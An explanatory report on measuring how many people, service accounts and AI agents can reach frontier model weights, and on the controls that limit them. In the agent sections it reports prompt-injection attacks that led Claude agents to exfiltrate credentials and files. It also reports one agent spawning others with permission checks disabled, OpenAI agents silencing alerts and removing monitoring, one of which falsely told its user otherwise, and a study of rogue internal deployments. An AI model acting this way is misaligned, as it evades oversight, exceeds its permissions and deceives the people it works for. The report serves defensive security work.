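| Information customer | The chief information security officer |
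| Data source | Permission systems, the grant tool, staff and contractor records, and access logs |
| Reporting format | A table of the four measures and a line chart of the past year |

Schroeder and her co-authors divide measures into four types. The number of standing holders is a measure of implementation, which tracks whether a developer has put a control in place. A fall in that number shows that the developer has removed people's permissions, but not how much harder the weights have become to steal. Showing that would take a measure of effectiveness, such as the results of simulated thefts.

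The guide also advises choosing how often to collect data based on how fast what is being measured changes. Standing access might change a few times a week, but a four-hour grant can start and end within a morning. The fictional developer would therefore log grants continuously and export the other entitlements weekly.

Schroeder and colleagues want someone other than the data's owner to collect the data where possible, to avoid a conflict of interest. The manager of the access system, for example, may be reluctant to report that too many people have access. The guide accepts that a small organisation may be unable to separate the two jobs.

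It isn't clear who has these jobs at real AI companies. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks, company reports and laws to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs its internal AI systems. They found plenty about the controls that enforce access rules, but nobody named as responsible for the access policy itself. They acknowledge that companies may have such a person and not disclose it. Until companies name that person, outsiders don't know whom to ask when the number rises.

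### Do temporary grants reduce the risk?

Microsoft has tried to reduce both how many people have powerful access and how long they have it. Its archived page describes changes to the global administrator role, which gives broad control over a company's Microsoft cloud services. Microsoft cut the number of candidates for the role by 83% and removed every standing holder except a break-glass account. The same percentage cut would take the fictional developer from 72 people to about 12. But Microsoft doesn't give the starting number, and the total number of users in the system kept growing slowly as the company added more roles. Some automated service accounts also kept permanent access.

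Microsoft normally grants administrator access for between four and eight hours, according to its description of the programme. Every quarter, the employee, the manager and the owner of the role must all agree that the employee still needs the role. The team behind the programme supported more than 40,000 administrators, so a company can have a very large number of privileged staff even when each grant is short.

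In its summary of a November 2025 progress report, Microsoft says that it has reduced standing administrator access to its engineering systems, without saying by how much, and that it now requires just-in-time elevation. It also describes a programme to reduce high privileges as 78% complete, but that figure covers applications, not people.

Google has tried to make most human access unnecessary. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a Google project to make its production environment safer by requiring every change to go through automation, pass a software check or use an audited emergency route. Engineers who need to intervene use "safe proxies", programs that run a limited set of commands for them. The proxies run harmless commands immediately but require another person's approval for risky ones. By June 2024, Google said that grants for its most sensitive production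 roles were "exceedingly rare", though it didn't publish a number.

None of these figures show whether thefts became less common, so the case for temporary access depends mainly on reasoning about particular attacks and accidents. It is convincing for accidents. Czapiński and Wolafka gave the example of an engineer who means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the name and hits one that is in use. An engineer without active privileges can't make that mistake. Temporary access also helps against malware that briefly infects a computer and uses whatever permissions are active at the time. If the fictional developer's 60 eligible people had standing access, they would account for 43,200 person-hours a month. With temporary grants they account for 180, a reduction of 99.6%.

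This percentage is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can request a grant. Microsoft argues that a thief with an administrator's smartcard and PIN would still have to get through the just-in-time process to gain any access rights. How much that helps depends on the process. At the fictional developer, software approves every request, so a thief who controls an eligible account can fill in a form and receive four hours of access. In its security guidance for customers, Microsoft warns that when the global administrator role needs no approval, attackers can quickly take over a company's whole cloud environment and leave back doors that persist after someone detects the break-in.

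Four hours is also plenty of time to steal a model. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the half-terabyte version of a trillion-weight model in about 67 minutes. Temporary access protects the weights much better when the developer also strictly limits how fast data can leave. At the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example, a thief could take at most 1.6 megabytes during a four-hour grant.

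Automatic approval still has some value because it creates a record of who asked, when and why. A request at three in the morning from someone on holiday could trigger an alarm, and Microsoft's guidance makes the same point about detectable signals. But the alarm has to reach someone who can respond within about an hour, or the copy will be complete. Kumar and Shin suggest that companies begin with automatic approval, review the requests and then require manual approval for certain tasks. This is a reasonable way to introduce a new system without stopping everyone's work, but reading the full weights of a frontier model should be among the first tasks to move to manual approval.

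If another person must approve access, a thief needs an accomplice, a second stolen account or an approver who doesn't look closely. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It didn't say how many people could request or approve access. A second approver also doesn't help much if they agree to everything. A developer could check for this by reporting the share of requests its approvers refuse and how long they take to decide. Google's requirement that some requests refer to a current emergency also gives the approver a fact to verify.

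The approval rule for temporary access determines how many people to count in Nevo's formula for the chance that an insider leaks the weights. If each person is 99.9% trustworthy, that chance is about 1.2% with 12 people and 7% with 72. If approval is automatic, the fictional developer should count all 72, because a dishonest person who is eligible for temporary access can get it without anyone's help. If an independent colleague had to approve every grant, the 60 eligible people would pose a smaller risk than the 12 with permanent access, though the formula doesn't show how much smaller.

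Renewals can turn temporary access back into standing access. An engineer who took a four-hour grant each morning and another each afternoon would have access for 176 hours in a month with 22 working days, yet would never be counted as a standing holder. A single 90-day grant has a similar effect. To prevent this, a developer could limit the length of each grant and count anyone whose grants cover more than a stated share of the month as a standing holder. Google reviews its grants partly to find out why people needed them, so that it can build tools that make future requests unnecessary.

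Access can also outlast the grant. Google warns that someone with direct command-line access to a production service could steal credentials and use them to retain access. The log would then show a four-hour grant that expired on schedule, even though the intruder continued to get in under another identity. Reviewers therefore need to examine what people did during a grant as well as whether it ended on time.

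The fictional developer could comply with RAND's rule against persistent access by making its 12 standing holders request grants like everyone else. This would cut the number of standing holders to zero and probably cut the person-hours by more than 90%, but a thief who controlled any of the 72 accounts could still get the weights by filling in a form. RAND's other SL3 rules would prohibit access without review, because they require security staff to review sensitive actions beforehand. Adding that review might barely change the four measures, so the developer should state its approval rule alongside them.

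## How should service accounts and AI agents be counted?

A *service account* is an identity that software uses to log in to other systems. A program that answers customers' questions needs one to fetch the model's weights when it starts, which may be at night, when no manager is available to approve the request. Service accounts therefore tend to keep standing access even where staff have lost it, as some did at Microsoft. The fictional developer has 15 service accounts that can read the weights. In a 30-day month, they have 15 × 720 = 10,800 account-hours of access, more than the 8,820 person-hours for all its staff.

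### Which software needs the weights

A training job loads the weights into the memory of many machines and adjusts them over weeks or months. At intervals, another program saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy the work. Other programs then test, copy, run and back up these checkpoints.

| Software | What it does with the weights | Least access that would be enough |
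|---|---|---|
| Training job | Loads the weights and adjusts them | Read the checkpoint from which this run starts |
| Checkpoint writer | Saves copies during training | Create new files, without opening old ones |
| Evaluation pipeline | Tests what each checkpoint can do and how it behaves | Query a running model, unless the test looks inside it |
| Inference server | Loads the finished weights and answers requests | Read one released version |
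| Deployment tool | Copies the weights to the data centres that will run them | Read one approved version and write to approved locations |
| Backup job | Keeps spare copies | Copy the encrypted files, without the key |

An engineer in a hurry may give several of these programs the same account to avoid setting up permissions for each one. A checkpoint writer that shares the training job's account can then open old checkpoints, although it only has to save new ones.

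A developer can measure this excess by comparing what an account is allowed to do with what the access log shows it has done. If an account is allowed to open 200 checkpoints and has opened four in the past 90 days, 98% of that permission went unused. Some unused permissions are necessary. A backup account might not restore anything for years, but the developer would still want it to work after a fire. So the percentage is best used to decide which accounts to ask about first.

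### Owners and controllers

The number of service accounts is a poor measure by itself. One inference account may serve thousands of machines but counts only once. The fictional developer could also cut its count from 15 to one by merging its accounts into a single account with all their permissions, but the backup job could then decrypt the weights, and a thief would need only one key to use every permission. Splitting an account into several narrower ones raises the count but reduces the damage that one stolen key can do.

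The people behind each account matter more than the account itself. The *owner* of a service account is the person who is responsible for it, decides whether it still needs its permissions, and responds when it behaves unexpectedly. A *controller* is anyone who can make the account act. The owner may be a manager who has never worked on the software, while dozens of engineers control the account without any record linking them to it.

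An engineer can control a service account in several ways. She may be able to read its password or key, request a temporary token in its name, or edit the program that runs under it or the configuration file that sets where the program's output goes. On some shared clusters she only has to submit a job, because the cluster runs her whole team's jobs under one account. In each case the access log shows a routine read of the weights by the service account.

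People without permission can also gain control of a credential. The contractors who obtained an API key for Mythos Preview used it on models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, this access remained available for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The company then contained it within 90 minutes. The key only let them query models, but a key that allowed them to read the weights might also circulate unnoticed for weeks.

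To find out who controls the accounts, the security team exports the permissions on the credential store, the code repositories, the job scheduler and the account settings. It then replaces groups with their members and matches logins to people, as it did for human access. At the fictional developer, 40 people can change the code that the 15 accounts run. Of those 40, 15 people are already among the 72 who have standing access or may request a grant. The other 25 were not counted before because they have no permissions on the weight files. Anyone else who can read the accounts' credentials would also be counted.

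If these 25 people can deploy a change on their own, the developer should count them with the people who can read the weights, which raises the headcount from 72 to 97. Nevo's formula then gives a leak probability of about 9% instead of 7%, assuming each person is 99.9% trustworthy. Engineers who need a colleague's approval for every change add less risk, so the developer should report them separately.

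Code review rarely covers everything. In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, a Claude model looks for security flaws and for changes that do something other than their stated purpose, and automatic tests check rules such as which machines may exchange data. This review covers most of the significant code for model development and infrastructure, but only some of the research code. Evaluation pipelines often begin as research code, so a developer with a similar policy should first check whether any unreviewed pipeline can load the weights.

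Reviewers also tend to judge one change at a time. Carlucci and colleagues found nothing in developers' public documents that would catch a gradual drift in access policy. An engineer might let a testing program save its results to a new location, and a month later let it read more files. Each change looks ordinary to its reviewer, but together they could let the program copy a checkpoint to somewhere it doesn't belong.

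### What to report about service accounts

Four measures describe service accounts better than a bare total.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that can read the weights | Count each account once, however many machines use it | Merging accounts lowers the number and may raise the risk |
| Accounts without a named owner | Count accounts whose listed owner is missing, has left or is only a team | An owner may not know who controls the account |
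| Age of credentials | Days since the company issued each password or key; report the oldest and the median | A new key may lie in the same exposed place as the old one |
| People who control each account | Count the distinct people for each account, then for all accounts together | People who can act alone look the same as people who need approval |

Reports should list the age of the oldest credential separately because a median can hide it. If 14 of the fictional developer's accounts used keys issued this morning and the fifteenth used a key from three years ago, the median age would be less than a day. The old key could have spread to laptops, scripts and chat messages, and some of the people who copied it may have left the company.

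A credential's age matters because a limit on it also limits how long a thief can use the credential. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the key will work for another 45 days on average. A token that expires after an hour will work for another 30 minutes on average. Anthropic makes its privileged cloud identities log in again every hour for this reason. But a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 225 gigabytes in 30 minutes, and RAND would have the developer of a two-terabyte model plan for the theft of 200 gigabytes.

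Short-lived tokens also do little against a thief who controls the machine where the program runs, since that machine keeps receiving new ones. Anthropic's location rule instead blocks operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. A thief then has to work from inside the company's network, where limits on outgoing data still apply.

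Adding up the number of people who can control each account can count the same person more than once. If five people control one account and eight control another, with three people in both groups, the sum is 13 but there are only ten people. The fictional developer's total of 40 counts each person once across all 15 accounts. The figures for individual accounts are still useful for deciding where to cut access first, because an account that 30 people can control is a better place to start than one that three people can control.

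### Agents that borrow an employee's identity

An *AI agent* is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, for example by running commands or editing files. Unlike with other software, nobody specifies in advance exactly what an agent will do. Developers nonetheless give agents wide access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine.

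In the simplest arrangement, an agent runs under the login of the employee who started it. The agent can then do whatever she can do, and the logs may attribute its actions to her. If one of the fictional developer's 12 standing holders starts an agent this way, the access list still shows 12 because the agent has no identity of its own, but a program that acts on text from many sources can now also reach the weights.

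In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file with the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, but all the runs used the same prompt, so this is not a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on defences inside the model here, because the instruction came from the user. Its answer was to block the outgoing connection and keep the credentials file where the agent could not open it.

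Asking the employee to approve each step is a weaker protection than it sounds. Claude Code originally asked users to approve actions such as running commands, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Many of those requests presumably deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

Agents that use people's logins also undermine just-in-time access. At the fictional developer, software approves every request for a four-hour grant. An agent running under the account of any of the 60 eligible people could therefore request and receive access to the weights without human involvement, unless the request form required a physical action such as touching a security key. The developer should record, for each of the 72 people, whether agents can use that person's privileged entitlements or request new ones.

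### Agents with an identity of their own

A developer can instead give an agent its own account with fewer permissions than the employee has. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, does something close to this. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and each session gets a limited token that can be revoked without locking out the user. With a design like this, investigators can separate the agent's actions from the person's.

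An AI agent that can read the weights counts as a service account. If the fictional developer created an account for one, its number of service accounts would rise from 15 to 16. Everyone allowed to give the agent instructions would count as a controller, because asking an agent to copy a file takes less effort than editing a program to do it. A rule that the agent may not copy weights would help only if something outside the agent enforced it.

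Agents can start other agents, and a new token for each session could produce thousands of identities in a day. Counting them all would make the total less useful. It makes more sense to count *agent roles*, meaning the distinct sets of permissions an agent can receive, and to report separately how many sessions ran under each role. A role that can read the weights counts even if nobody uses it that month, just as an eligible person counts without requesting a grant.

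People can also influence an AI agent more loosely, through the text it reads, which is mostly not true of service accounts. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the malicious prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat system, to discuss it. When someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, the staff added a marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Anyone who can write to a source an agent reads may be able to steer it, which could include a stranger who edits a public web page. There are too many such people, and their influence is too unreliable, to count them as controllers. A developer can instead list the sources an agent reads and keep agents that read outside text away from the weights.

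A separate identity also fails if the agent can pick up another one. In an attack on Cowork that outsiders reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to function. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only the session's own token. A security team should therefore count any credentials an agent can find, in addition to the permissions of its assigned account.

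Giving agents their own accounts raises the number of identities with access, but letting them use employees' logins does not. A developer that had promised to keep its count low could therefore be tempted to have agents use employees' logins, which is riskier. Publishing both the number of agent roles and the number of people whose agents can use their privileged access would remove most of that temptation.

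### What developers disclosed about agents' permissions in 2026

In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed its protections for model weights, then wrote that the model occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access", which makes a leak of confidential data more likely. In a footnote to that sentence, the company notes that it removed some content to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic also reported that it used either restricted environments or blocking classifiers for its most autonomous agents, and thought the model could probably get past at least one of these safeguards.

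Later that year, an agent at Anthropic got more freedom than the company intended. According to two blog commentaries on the August 2026 risk report (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*; rud.is, 2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging or monitoring this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions that nobody had removed, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic noticed when agents deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident.

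An export of permissions would have shown only the employee, and a search of the agent logs would have found nothing. To catch such cases, a developer would have to compare its register of agents with the programs running on a sensitive cluster. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

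METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covers unregistered agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could make one that would be hard to shut down. The report was a more independent look at agents' access than the companies' own reports, although the companies could redact their private information or leave the exercise silently, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important.

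In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that developers tell regulators approximately how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including access to the weights of retired but highly capable models. Developers would also report whether their AI models can run commands and with what privileges, how much model-written code goes into use without human review, and whether models can raise their own access. These are the right questions, and the number of agent roles that can read the weights would be a natural addition. The share of unreviewed code also matters for the count, because an agent that can change an inference server's code without review controls that server's account.

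### Agents that can change the controls

Privileged access includes the ability to change the controls that protect the weights, so an agent can have it without being able to open a weight file. In September 2026 OpenAI said the protections for its internal work on GPT-6 Astra and similar models included stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything its agents do. The following month it disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring of AI behaviour.

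ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One silenced automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring component during a software migration, then falsely told the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested this could be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

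Neither case involved a reported theft of weights. But both agents had the technical access to do what they did, and an access count should record that ability regardless of how their instructions are interpreted. A developer can list the agent roles that can edit monitoring code, silence alerts or change permissions, and require a person to approve any such change. OpenAI said it was working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable. Until a developer has such safeguards in place, an agent that can switch off the alerts on weight access belongs in the same category as a human administrator who can.

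## How should training machines, inference machines and backups be counted?

Permissions on a weight file protect only that file. Once a machine has loaded the weights into memory, whoever administers the machine may be able to read them there, and a backup is a second file with its own permissions. Of the 30 people who administer hosts or backups at the fictional developer, 12 are the standing holders. The other 18 have no permission to open the weights and no control over the 15 service accounts, so no count so far has included them.

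To find the people with privileged access to a model's weights, a developer first has to know where the weights are. A single model can exist in hundreds of copies, and some of them remain for years after the last customer stops using the model.

### From the first checkpoint to the last backup

A training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours for 90 days produces 540 of them. The early ones are worth little, but one from the final week may be almost as capable as the finished model. It may also predate the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, in which case a thief would not have to undo that training.

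Researchers copy some checkpoints to their own clusters and train variants of them. Engineers make compressed versions that cost less to run. Deploying and backing up the model then adds copies at other sites. When the developer retires the model, customers can no longer query it, but the files usually stay where they were.

| Copy | Where it is | When it has to be readable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in training | Memory of the training machines | Throughout the run |
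| Checkpoint | Storage near the training machines | When a run resumes from it or someone tests it |
| Research copy | A research cluster | During experiments |
| Compressed version | The machine that makes it, then storage | During compression and whenever a machine runs it |
| Inference copy | Disks and memory in each data centre | As long as the machine answers requests |
| Backup | Separate storage, preferably at another site | During a restoration or a test of one |
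| Retired model | An archive | Only if someone runs it again |

All these copies can be encrypted on disk, and an encrypted copy is useless without its key. The people to count are therefore those who administer machines while the weights are readable, and those who can reach both a stored copy and its key.

Compression affects the count because it can let a whole model fit on one machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight AI chips, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight needs 11 such chips, so it must be split across two servers. At 4 bits, it fits on three.

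### Keeping a register of copies

A register is a list of every place where a developer's weights exist, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. Each row describes one version of a model in one location. A useful row contains:

- the model, the version and the number of bits per weight
- the building, the storage system or cluster, and the company that runs it
- a fingerprint of the files, which is a short code computed from their contents
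- the key that decrypts them
- the person responsible for the copy and the reason it exists
- the date someone made it, who approved it and when it should be deleted
- the groups that administer the machines

The 540 checkpoints from one training run can share a row, as long as that row includes the number of checkpoints and the age of the oldest. Listing them separately would make the other rows hard to find.

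The security team can fill most of the register from existing records, such as the deployment tool's logs, the settings of training jobs and the backup system's catalogue. It should then compare the rows with the approvals for new copies. A row without an approval suggests that someone bypassed the approval process. If an approved copy is missing from the register, someone may have made it without registering it.

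### Searching for unregistered copies

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5 security, expected this to become rarer. She also estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, though she stressed that companies don't publish this. The laptop copies count against that estimate, because RAND bans weights from laptops at SL2 and a developer that had such copies still had work to do at that level.

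The simplest search looks for files with the same fingerprint as a registered copy. It finds exact duplicates quickly, but it misses compressed and retrained versions because changing even one weight completely changes the fingerprint. A second search can compare the list of matrices and their dimensions that often appears at the start of a weight file, since a retrained copy usually has the same list as the original.

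Neither search works on encrypted archives, so the team should also look for large files of any kind. For a two-terabyte model, RAND's planning figure of 200 gigabytes would be a sensible threshold. The team can also check the key manager's log, which shows which machines requested decryption of the weights. Any machine in the log but not on the register needs an explanation. Cloud bills can help too, because storage charges can reveal forgotten copies.

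A search that finds no stray copies of the weights may have missed some. To test the search, the security team can plant harmless files that resemble weights and count how many it finds. If it finds seven of ten planted files and three real stray copies, about four stray copies probably exist, so the search missed about one. This estimate assumes that real copies are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful if someone hid them on purpose.

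RAND suggests planting fake weights for a different purpose, to detect unauthorized access. The decoy sits on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to use, and opening it triggers an alert. RAND notes that many experts think decoys don't work. A developer that uses them should give the search team a confidential list of the decoys, or the team will report each one as a stray copy and reveal it to the staff.

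The team needs to delete any real stray copy it finds, and investigators need to find out who could open the copy while it was unregistered and whether anyone did. The copy should still appear in that month's figures, even if the team deletes it within an hour of finding it.

### RAND's storage requirements

RAND's rules for storing weights become much stricter between SL2 and SL4.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
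|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted places | Servers with access control and encryption | A few centrally managed stores | Set-ups physically separate from the outside world |
| Stray copies | A technical block or regular searches for copies that break the rules | Staff cannot make their own copies | As at SL3 |
| Machines | May have other uses | Not shared with less secure software or other organisations | As at SL3, with unneeded ports and wireless parts removed |
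| Cloud | A standard cloud data centre is enough | A separate cloud network for sensitive data | At least a separate room for the developer's machines |
| Entry | Guards and a log of visitors | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route | No one person or pair can enter without further approval |
| Outgoing data | No overall limit | A limit on some interfaces | A hardware limit on all connections together, such as 5% of the weights a year |

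RAND is inconsistent about SL2. Its summary calls it critical to bring all copies into a limited number of monitored systems, but its detailed rules allow multiple untracked copies on the internal network. A developer could satisfy the detailed rules with a register that omits many copies. At this level, the number of unregistered copies each search finds is probably the most informative measure, because it shows how far the register can be trusted.

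At SL3, staff should have no way to make an unregistered copy, so the right target is zero and any such copy is evidence of a failure. SL3 also requires sweeps of the premises, hourly for intruders and roughly monthly for hidden devices, so the search for stray copies extends to the building.

Locations are harder to compare at SL4 because RAND lets a developer draw the protected boundary round a single machine or a whole data centre. Either would count as one location on the register, but the data centre could contain thousands of hosts and everyone who maintains them. A developer could cut its number of locations from 20 to two by moving everything into two big buildings, and more people might then be able to reach the weights.

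The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by proposing "weight enclaves", isolated networks that contain the weights and only the software that needs them. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. A drive carrying weights in transit is also a copy, so it needs its own row in the register until someone wipes it.

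### Does a fortieth of a model count?

Suppose a two-terabyte model is split evenly across 40 machines, so each holds 50 gigabytes, or 2.5% of the weights. That is well below the 25% that RAND thought might be dangerous, but above 1%, which RAND was unsure would be useful. Four machines together hold 10%, which is RAND's more cautious threshold.

The developer should still count all 40 as hosts. They usually share settings and administrators, so an intruder who can control one can often control the rest. "One complete copy on 40 hosts" is more informative than either number alone.

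People should be counted by the total share of the weights they can reach. An administrator who can log in to all 40 machines can reach the whole model. A technician whose badge opens one cabinet holding one machine can reach 2.5% and belongs on a separate list. Shares can't always be added together, because machines can hold the same part. If five data centres each split the model in the same way, someone who could reach the first machine in all five would have only 2.5% of the weights.

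The share should be measured in weights rather than bytes, because a thief could copy only 4 of the 16 bits in each weight and still have every weight on the machine, in 12.5 gigabytes.

### Backups, snapshots and retired models

Backups are easy to forget because nobody uses them. The developer should give each one a deletion date when making it, then report how many are overdue and how late the oldest is. A backup due for deletion on 1 March that still exists on 30 June is 121 days overdue.

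The easiest way to make this figure look better is to postpone deletion dates, so the report should also give the number of extensions and the number of copies with no deletion date. Some extensions are reasonable, such as when a court has ordered the company to keep records. A developer can also make an encrypted backup unusable by destroying its key, which may be quicker than finding every file. This works only if no copy of the key survives, including in the key manager's backups.

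A *snapshot* records the state of a disk or file system at one moment, and it can preserve the permissions as well as the files. If a research group could read the weights in March and the developer removed its permission in June, the March snapshot still lists the group. Some storage systems let users browse old snapshots, where members of the group can still open the weights. Restoring the snapshot may also bring the old permission back. Cloud snapshots often have separate sharing settings, so an administrator could give another account access to a snapshot without changing the permissions on the original disk.

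An export of current permissions misses older permissions preserved in snapshots, so the security team should export those separately and compare them with today's list. Whoever restores a snapshot should apply today's permissions before anyone else can use it. Short retention periods also help, because a snapshot deleted after 30 days can't preserve a permission for much longer than that.

Fewer people and machines need access to a retired model than to one in service. No inference machine has to load it, so the developer can move it to an archive, replace its key and remove the permissions used to serve customers. Retirement doesn't change what the model can do. Whether it needs the same protection depends on its capabilities and on whether equally capable models are already public, so the register should state why the developer is keeping it.

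### Five measures

| Measure | What to count | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered locations | Stores, clusters and data centres on the register, each once | One location may be a single server or an entire building |
| Unregistered copies found | All stray copies found during the month, including those since deleted | Zero may mean that nobody looked, so add the share of storage searched |
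| Hosts holding readable weights | Machines with any part of the weights readable in memory, at the month's peak | The number rises and falls with customer demand |
| People who administer those hosts | Everyone who can take full control of them, remotely or in person | A cloud company's staff may be missing |
| Age of overdue backups | Days since the deletion date, for the oldest backup, with the number overdue | Someone can postpone the date |

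The number of hosts is a poor guide to the number of insiders. A developer that adds a thousand inference machines to existing data centres may need no new administrators, while opening one new data centre with ten machines could add dozens of technicians.

To find host administrators, the security team has to export permissions from several systems, including the operating system on each host, the *hypervisor* (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the tool that assigns jobs to machines, and the remote management tools for restarting or repairing them. For backups, the team needs to know who can restore a copy and who can use the key that decrypts it. Staff who can do only one of these belong on a separate list, because they would need an accomplice to obtain the weights.

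If all 18 of the fictional developer's uncounted administrators can reach readable weights, its headcount rises from 97 to 115. If each person is 99.9% trustworthy, Nevo's formula then gives a leak probability of about 11%, up from 9%. The other 12 administrators are already counted, but they can reach the weights by two routes, so revoking their file permissions would not remove them from the count.

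### Machines in someone else's data centre

A developer that rents machines can't export a list of the permissions held by the cloud company's staff. Some of those staff can control the hypervisor remotely and others can physically access the machines, so some may be able to reach the weights whether or not the definition counts them as insiders. If the cloud company rents its building or uses outside firms to repair its hardware, the landlord's staff or the repair workers may also have physical access.

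At SL3, RAND wants any supplier whose employees could access sensitive material, including the weights, to be as secure as the developer. That implies asking the supplier how many of its people have access. A developer's contract could require the cloud company to report how many people can control the layer beneath the rented machines, how many can enter the room unescorted, and how many of these people have standing access. If the company refuses, the developer should enter "unknown" in its figures, because leaving the row out would look the same as zero.

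RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet its SL4 isolation rules, but thought a more specialised service might. The alternative is to make it technically impossible for the cloud company's staff to read what they host.

### How confidential computing works

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to protect the weights while a machine is using them. Asad and Grunseid explain that without it, anyone with enough control over the host can read the weights, for example through the hypervisor or the operating system.

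In the tested system, an Intel processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor and the operating system never receive. Nvidia's AI chips extend this protection to their connection with the processor and to the traffic between chips. An administrator can still start the machine, stop it and assign it work, but should see only encrypted data when trying to read its memory.

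The developer also needs to know that the protection is switched on. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware measures the software loaded when the protected machine starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer can set up its key manager to check the signature and the measurement before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. If a cloud administrator had loaded altered software, the measurement would not match the expected value and the machine would not receive the decryption key.

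RAND set three conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights. The hardware has to resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights has to be created inside the protected environment and never leave it. The environment may run only signed code, audited in advance, that can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. Without the last condition, a researcher allowed to run any program on the machine could copy the weights, even if the hardware kept them hidden from its administrator.

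### What it had achieved by 2026

Slowdown is no longer a strong objection to using confidential computing when running models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an older Nvidia chip, the H100, processed 4% to 8% less text with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, then tested the newer B200 by running the same work on the same machine with and without the protection. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, but poorly configured software could lose 30% to 40%. A developer that tried confidential computing without adjusting its software might therefore wrongly conclude that it was too slow.

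Confidential computing slows training more than inference. On eight chips in one server, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13%, all from encrypting the traffic between chips. They didn't measure traffic between servers, which a frontier training run depends on, and they expected confidential computing to be harder there. It also disables some of the tools engineers use to diagnose slow programs, because those tools could leak data. Training and research machines are therefore likely to stay in the count of readable hosts for longer than inference machines.

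The tests needed virtual machines, but some developers rent whole servers without a hypervisor (bare metal). Nvidia launched a version of its confidential computing service for such servers in October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated machines in other companies' data centres, with attestation and isolation in hardware. This arrangement matters most for counting cloud staff, although the launch doesn't show how many developers use it.

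None of this establishes that the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid took the security for granted and measured only its price.

### Known limits

Someone with physical access to a machine can still extract secrets from its encrypted memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, that do this with a device installed inside the machine. They exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, so a real fix requires new hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no countermeasures because its product was never designed to protect against physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. As of October 2025, nobody had found evidence that criminals or spies had used the newer of the two attacks.

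*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to reach them to install anything. Guarding the building protects much less against technicians than against intruders, because technicians already work inside. They are also among the people a developer would most like to leave out of its count.

Thiergart and colleagues found further gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The chips rely on the ordinary processor next to them for part of their protection, so a weakness in the processor can expose the weights on the chips. The chips also can't stop someone from combining approved operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. And the weights must be unencrypted inside the chip during computation, so the draft standard calls for the chip itself to resist tampering, which vendors don't promise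 for commercial products.

### When an administrator can come off the count

Confidential computing gives a developer good grounds to stop counting an administrator if all of these are true:

- Every host the person administers uses it, and the developer checks the attestation before releasing the key.
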